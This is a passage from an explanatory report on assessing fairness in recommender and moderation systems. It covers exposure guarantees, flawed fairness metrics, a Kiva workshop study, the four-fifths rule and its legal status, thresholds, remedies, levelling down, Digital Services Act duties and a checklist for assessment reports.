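Fairness to consumers usually concerns how well the system works for them, whereas fairness to providers usually concerns exposure. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, defines consumer fairness in terms of differences in the effectiveness of recommendations. Unequal effectiveness is a quality-of-service harm if it leaves one group worse off. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* cites studies that found differences in effectiveness by language, gender, age and taste.

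A music service can improve one listener's recommendations without making anyone else's worse, because recommending a song doesn't use it up. If 60% of the recommendations suit English speakers but only 40% suit Finnish speakers, the service could close the gap by making the English speakers' recommendations worse, but it would do better to collect more data on Finnish music or adapt the model to Finnish listeners. An assessor should therefore report the quality of each group's recommendations as well as the gap between them.

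This reasoning has limits. Jobs, flats and second-hand clothes do run out, so recommending the same flat to 1,000 people is of little use to most of them. Consumers can also be worse off when a platform guarantees providers exposure.

### What exposure guarantees cost consumers

Earlier researchers had found that a platform could sometimes guarantee exposure to every provider without making consumers worse off. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested whether this still holds when each consumer gets several recommendations. The study used film ratings, Amazon reviews and a synthetic dataset, and required the system to recommend every provider a minimum number of times. At the strictest setting, this minimum was the highest that any allocation could guarantee to every provider.

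The guarantee did almost no harm to consumers when each received one recommendation, but when each received ten, the average relevance of their recommendations fell by 15% to 25%.

The number of recommendations each listener gets affects how well an equal division among artists can match listeners' tastes. Suppose a service has 1,000 listeners and 100 artists, one of whom suits only 30 listeners. If each listener gets one recommendation, an equal division gives every artist 10 listeners, and the service can easily find 10 who like this artist. If each listener gets ten, every artist gets 100 listeners, so the service has to recommend this artist to at least 70 people whom the music doesn't suit. Even with one recommendation each, an equal division matches listeners' tastes well only if those tastes are varied. If nearly everyone prefers the same few stars, the service has to recommend other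 artists to most listeners.

Seputis and colleagues also compared groups of consumers, which they formed mostly by taste, such as fans of a film genre. When the system maximised average relevance, or the relevance for the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups got 20% to 40% less relevance than advantaged ones. The team reduced these gaps with conditional value at risk, a measure that concentrates on the worst outcomes. It first calculates each group's loss, which is the average over its members of

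1 − (relevance of the recommended items ÷ relevance of the person's best possible list).

The system then minimises the average loss among the worst-off groups. With ten groups and a setting of 0.8, for example, it averages the losses of the worst two. This improved results for those groups without much loss to the others. The approach resembles the priority some philosophers give to the worst off.

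But the relevance scores come from the recommender itself. If those scores are badly wrong about what a group likes, the list ranked best for that group will be poor, yet the calculated loss from showing it will still be zero. The method therefore can't detect a platform's failure to learn a group's preferences, though it can prevent the platform from sacrificing the preferences it does know about to help providers.

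Moderate guarantees sometimes improved simulated business results. The share of stock sold often rose because the system directed buyers away from items that were about to sell out. That benefit wouldn't apply to songs, which don't sell out. The value of sales rose too, but Seputis and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly because they had assigned higher values to less popular items.

The study was a simulation on existing data, and it assumed that every place in a list gets the same attention. Under that assumption, the job site that listed three men above three women would count as giving all six the same exposure. The loss from guaranteeing real attention, rather than just a place on the list, could be larger or smaller than these figures.

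### Faults in the fairness metrics

Researchers have used more than 30 metrics to measure the fairness of recommender systems. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) summarise their studies of several of these, in which they found faults that could mislead people who use the metrics.

Some metrics can't reach the ends of their own scales. The Gini coefficient shows how this can happen. Say a small service has 1,000 songs and 50 listeners, each of whom gets ten recommendations. That makes 500 recommendations, so at least 500 songs get none. Even if 500 different songs get one each, which is the most equal result possible, the Gini coefficient is 0.5. The least equal result is that all the listeners get the same ten songs, which gives 0.99. A service that scores 0.6 may look rather unfair on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is close to the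 best it could do. Rampisela and colleagues correct such metrics by rescaling them:

corrected score = (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible).

Here the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.99 − 0.5), or about 0.2. The 0.87 for the Deezer-derived model is also hard to interpret without knowing its lowest possible value.

Other metrics sometimes produce no score. Rampisela identifies this problem in an entropy-based measure that uses the logarithm of each item's share of exposure. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the calculation can fail if even one item gets no exposure, which is normal in a large music catalogue. Some metrics instead nearly always give a score close to perfect fairness, whatever the system does, so a developer who relied on one could in good faith report an excellent result for a very unfair system.

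The team also found that metrics for groups can't replace metrics for individuals. Women and men could have the same average exposure even if one female star gets nearly all of the women's exposure. Some other metrics duplicate each other, so a report that lists five good scores may contain only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

Rampisela and colleagues suggest that designers of a metric check which inputs make it fail, which produce its highest and lowest scores, and how sensitive it is to changes. An assessor can apply the same checks to an existing metric by running it on two rankings, one built to be equal and one built to be unequal. These checks show whether the metric behaves sensibly, but not whether equal exposure is the right goal.

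### Procedure and respect at a microlender

Developers normally choose a recommender system's goal themselves. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, describe a typical process in which a platform's designers decide what to improve, test changes on existing data and then measure how users react. Users evaluate the designers' ideas but rarely help decide what the system is for. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users, providers and others whom the system affects should share in that decision.

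Kiva, a US non-profit, has somewhat widened the discussion among its own staff. People use its website to lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world, and a recommender system helps them choose. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments between December 2024 and June 2025. The employees designed search results and personalised emails that would be fair to borrowers or lenders, then discussed how Kiva could tell whether it had succeeded.

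The researchers interpreted the discussions using organisational justice, a theory that originally described how employees judge their treatment at work. Distributive justice concerns outcomes, such as who gets funded. Procedural justice concerns how the organisation makes its decisions. Interactional justice concerns whether it treats and represents people with respect. The exposure criteria above deal only with distributive justice.

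Staff had trouble defining a fair outcome. Every loan gets the same number of days on the site, whatever its size, and one participant doubted that treating different loans alike was fair to borrowers. If every 100 views bring in one $25 contribution, 2,000 views will fully fund a $500 loan but raise only a quarter of a $2,000 one. Participants were also unsure whether differences in funding speed would indicate unfairness. The most popular indicators were the number of lenders who become regular users and the funding rate of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete. Nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others.

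The procedural question was how far Kiva should influence lenders' choices. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. This resembles Biega and colleagues' idea of sharing attention over time. Another worried that deciding for lenders what counts as fair or valuable would be "playing God", and preferred to give them better filters. Personalised recommendations raised a similar difficulty. They may keep lenders coming back, which helps borrowers as a whole, but may also prevent lenders from discovering other kinds of loan. One proposal was to let lenders either search for themselves or have Kiva choose for them.

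Concerns about respect centred on how the site presents borrowers. Photographs help lenders see borrowers as people, but a participant guessed that a large, clear picture of a smiling face would attract more money, which would be unfair to borrowers without one. Staff also wanted lenders to understand a borrower's circumstances, yet many lenders don't read long descriptions. Equal exposure would not solve either problem, because two borrowers could appear equally often while one has a dignified portrait and the other a blurred picture with a misleading caption.

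Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as the features of photographs, the share of lenders who search for themselves and people's views of the system's fairness. They plan to put these indicators on a dashboard to help departments discuss their disagreements. The proposals are still untested, and some of the indicators would be hard to interpret. For example, a high share of lenders who follow recommendations could mean that they trust the system or that they can't find the filters.

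No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and working with borrowers in many countries would have been practically and ethically difficult. One author also works for Kiva, which helped recruit the participants. The workshops are therefore good evidence that staff see problems which exposure metrics leave out, but weaker evidence of what borrowers consider fair. Kiva could begin to find out through its local lending partners, for example by asking borrowers whether they chose their photograph and whether they recognise themselves in the description.

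## Setting thresholds, choosing a remedy and reporting the assessment

Kiva's staff had plenty of indicators to track, but they couldn't say how large a difference in funding speed would be unfair. An assessor has to answer that kind of question before deciding what to do about a measured disparity. Published research offers little help. Only about a quarter of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with a criterion, and few of those included a discussion of suitable thresholds. Practitioners often fall back on rules of thumb, such as a minimum ratio of 80% between groups.

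### The four-fifths rule

The 80% figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for judging hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. In the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a procedure generally shows "adverse impact" if any race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate.

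Suppose an employer hires 30 of 60 male applicants and 21 of 60 female applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 70%, so the procedure fails the 80% threshold. Hiring three more women would raise their rate to 40% and the ratio to exactly 80%.

The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule: a large gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers, and a small gap may count if it is significant both statistically and in practice. In this example, if women and men had equal chances, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact can defend it by showing that it is valid, for instance by showing that test scores predict job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

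In American law, disparate impact is an unjustified disadvantage caused by a seemingly neutral practice. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. They also have to choose a population for comparison. In a case about firefighters in Brooklyn, that might be the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City.

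A common definition in fairness research reduces this process to a single ratio, which it also calculates differently. The guidelines compare each group's rate with the highest group rate, while this definition divides the minority's rate by the majority's. If an employer hires 40% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants, the ratio under this definition is 1.5, which passes. Under the guidelines, the majority's rate is only 67% of the highest rate, which is evidence of adverse impact.

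On a platform, it is also unclear which outcome to count. The moderation model in the first section's example removes 12% of group A's posts and 6% of group B's. The ratio is 88/94, or 94%, if the assessor counts the posts that stay up, which passes easily, but one group's rate is half the other's if the assessor counts removals. The guidelines avoid this problem in hiring by specifying the selection rate, but no such convention exists for moderation.

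The rule's legal footing is now in doubt even for employers. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law. As of July, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. But National Law Review's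 *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that disparate-impact liability would survive because it is written into Title VII.

A platform therefore can't justify an 80% threshold just by citing employment law. It could more easily defend borrowing the procedure behind the rule, in which an organisation must justify its practice once a gap reaches a certain size, and look for an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

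### Grounds for a threshold

A ratio doesn't measure how many people a gap affects or how much it harms them. In the invented cases below, each group has a million members and group A's rate is always twice group B's.

| Problem and rates in A and B | Extra people affected in A | Loss | Reversibility | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly cropped photograph: 4% and 2% | 20,000 | A good preview | The user can fix it in seconds | Correct it in the next update |
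| Innocent post removed: 1% and 0.5% | 5,000 | Part of an audience | The platform can restore the post in a day, which is too late for urgent news | Correct it within weeks and speed up appeals |
| Account wrongly closed: 0.04% and 0.02% | 200 | Customers and contacts | Reopening takes weeks, and some customers never return | Stop automatic closures until engineers fix the fault |

The account closures affect the fewest people but need the fastest response, because the loss is severe and hard to reverse. A single ratio applied to all three cases would not reflect how severe or reversible each loss is.

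Sample size determines how confidently an assessor can say that a gap exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a two-point difference in false positive rates, and a review of 500 innocent posts from each group finds rates of 8% and 5%. The gap is three points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to six, so the true gap could be below the threshold. With 5,000 posts from each group and the same rates, the interval would run from just over two points to just under four, and the model would fail. When the interval includes the threshold, the assessor should collect more data. If the possible harm is severe, the platform should also take precautions in the meantime, since people could be harmed while the data is being collected.

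Some auditors convert measurements into grades of severity. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, illustrate their audit firm's method with a test of how often GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, reveals email addresses. The example concerns privacy, but the method could also apply to disparities. The highest severity starts at a rate of 60% for addresses that someone entered during use, but at 30% for addresses memorised from training data, because the user does not know that those are exposed.

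The firm bases the grade on the worst result instead of the average. The model revealed addresses entered during use in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the testers gave it more examples of leaking, so it got the lowest grade. The average of 45% would have hidden the 84% leak rate. The firm calls its thresholds for this risk a first calibration and keeps the thresholds for its other risks private. Clients who receive a grade for one of those other risks can't tell whether a slightly different threshold would have changed it.

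A threshold combines facts about the system with a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so the people who run the system shouldn't set it alone. They know what a change would require, but they benefit from a lenient threshold. People who have lost posts or accounts know better how serious the loss is. A regulator can make the threshold binding, as when the US government negotiated targets with Meta for housing advertisements. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing the results, since they may be tempted to choose one that the system already meets.

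### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what people lose and on what causes the loss. For instance, if a model accurately applies a bad rule, retraining it won't help.

| Remedy | Where it fits | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | The system misreads a group, as when speech recognition fails on an accent | The fault lies in the rule or in how people use the output |
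| Change the policy | The rule itself does harm, such as a ban on a word that a minority has reclaimed | The rule is sound but the model applies it badly |
| Give users control | The harm is a loss of choice or an unwelcome depiction, as with photograph cropping | Users can't see what they are missing, as with job advertisements |
| Offer an appeal | Errors are individual and a later correction still helps | The loss is immediate, or many people never appeal |
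| Pay compensation | The loss is past and measurable, such as advertising income | The harm is spread across a whole group, as with stereotyping |
| Withdraw the system | The system has no proven benefit, or its harm is severe and nobody can fix it soon | The replacement, such as hurried human review, does more harm |

An appeals process can widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose a model wrongly removes 1,000 of group A's posts and 400 of group B's, a ratio of 2.5 to one. If every appeal succeeds, but only 20% of group A's authors appeal, compared with 50% of group B's, group A is left with 800 wrongful removals and group B with 200, a ratio of four to one. The platform could reduce this effect by reviewing a sample of removals without waiting for complaints.

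Remedies often work best in combination. Retraining a faulty filter, for example, doesn't compensate creators who were underpaid because of it. The platform could pay them what they lost, offer a quick appeal while engineers retrain the model, and then check whether the new model has solved the problem.

### Levelling down

An automatic captioning system makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 words for speakers of dialect A and 150 for speakers of dialect B. The developers collect more recordings of dialect B, which reduces its errors to 120. They could close the remaining gap by making the captions worse for dialect A.

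| | Errors for A | Errors for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| After better data for B | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| After degrading A's captions | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| With a limit of 100 errors for everyone | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The third row is an example of levelling down. It achieves perfect parity, but it leaves speakers of dialect A worse off than in the second row and nobody better off.

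Nobody would choose this openly, but *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) shows how standard methods produce similar results. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets a parity requirement. Reversing a model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to reverse such decisions in favour of the worse-off group and against the better-off one.

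Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups closed partly because results got worse for the better-off group. The worse-off group also gained, but its gains didn't depend on the other group's losses. A developer who reported only the gap would have hidden those losses. They also cite work by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the true positive rate for every group.

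Courts have sometimes accepted levelling down. When Jackson, Mississippi, had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971. White residents lost their pools without Black residents gaining any. The closure also expressed contempt for Black residents, a harm that a comparison of access to pools would not show.

Removing a benefit from everyone can serve a purpose. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, which pressured the state to extend the right. Levelling down may also be justified where an unfair advantage uses up a scarce resource, such as the money that American colleges spend on men's sports. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such reasons rarely apply to machine learning, where developers seldom consider whether levelling down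 is justified.

### The case for minimum standards

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead of equal performance across groups. Under the limit of 100 errors, the captioning developers have to reduce the errors for dialect B from 120 to 100 or fewer, and making the captions worse for dialect A doesn't help them comply. A parity rule would let them comply by raising the errors for dialect A to 120.

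The team tested the idea on US census data by requiring a minimum rate of positive decisions for each sex. As the minimum rose, the women's rate increased until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. This usually lowered accuracy more than an ordinary parity rule did for the same reduction in the gap. The published graphs show results on the training data, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting its performance on new cases.

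Setting a minimum for one measure can also encourage harm elsewhere. A platform could catch at least 90% of the abuse aimed at every group by removing nearly every reply, so it would also need a limit on wrongful removals. This trade-off makes levelling down harder to recognise in moderation. Catching less of the abuse aimed at one group often means removing fewer innocent replies, so the assessor should count the people who wrote those replies before concluding that nobody benefits.

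A system can meet a minimum standard for every group and still perform much better for some groups than for others. An assessor should report these gaps and give them more weight where people compete for the same opportunities, as with job advertisements, than where they don't, as with captions.

### Measuring again after the decision

A single measurement soon goes out of date if a system's decisions affect the data it learns from. Suppose a model is deployed with a gap of two points, just within the limit, and the platform retrains it every month on the model's past decisions. If each retraining widens the gap by a fifth, the gap will be about six points after six months.

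The platform can detect this by having people review a random sample of posts every month, whatever the model decided about them. It should also repeat the assessment after any change to the model, the rules or the user base. It can keep a small group of users on the old system for comparison, as Twitter did with its chronological timeline, though this leaves those users exposed to any harm that the new system would prevent.

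Reviewers should use at least one measure that the developers didn't use to choose the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If developers choose a model because its false positive rates match on the test data, reviewers can't use the same data to tell whether the rates will match after deployment.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

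The European Union's Digital Services Act makes repeated assessment a legal duty for very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three of its articles set out the process:

- Article 34 requires platforms to assess the systemic risks from their services every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These include negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Platforms have to consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and how their recommender, moderation and advertising systems contribute to it.
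- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Its examples include changing a service's design, its terms, its moderation or its algorithms.
- Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit at the platform's own expense. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform that declines to follow the auditor's recommendations has to explain why.

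The act covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so a platform can't wait until people have suffered. But it sets no numerical limit on disparities and prescribes no fairness criterion. Two platforms could measure the same disparity, apply different thresholds and reach opposite conclusions about whether it needs a remedy. Auditors can check these conclusions properly only if the platforms state their thresholds.

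Platforms published their first reports under the act in late 2024. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of European advocacy groups, criticised the reports for focusing more on harmful content from users than on the platforms' own design. The group also found too little data to judge whether the platforms' remedies worked.

Platforms' own studies have been more specific, but they also leave gaps. Twitter specified a harm, a measure and a criterion in its study of image cropping, but no limit beyond which the disparity would be unacceptable. In its study of political amplification, it reported a measure but didn't decide which distribution would be fair. Meta's housing settlement included a measure and exact limits, but no test of whether more people found homes. In all three cases, an outsider can't trace the reasoning from a disparity to a demonstrated harm and then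 to a justified threshold.

### What a report should state

An outsider can check an assessment if the report states:

1. which system and version the assessor examined, on what dates, and which parts were outside the scope;
2. which groups the assessor compared, how the assessor knew who belonged to them, and how often that information is wrong;
3. the results for each group, with the numerators, denominators and margins of error, as well as the gap;
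4. what probably caused the gap, and what evidence supports this explanation;
5. who could lose what, by what mechanism and over what period, and whether anyone has shown that the loss occurs;
6. what the measure is supposed to capture, who labelled the data, and how the assessor tested the measure's validity;
7. which fairness criterion the assessor chose, which differences between people it treats as justified, and which other plausible criteria the system fails;
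8. the threshold, who set it and when, and how sample size, severity, reversibility and the number of people affected influenced it;
9. which remedies the platform considered, why it chose one, and how results changed for every group, including those that were better off before;
10. when the next measurement is due, what would trigger an earlier one, and who has to act on the result;
11. who paid for the assessment, which data and code outsiders can inspect, and what the platform has withheld and why.
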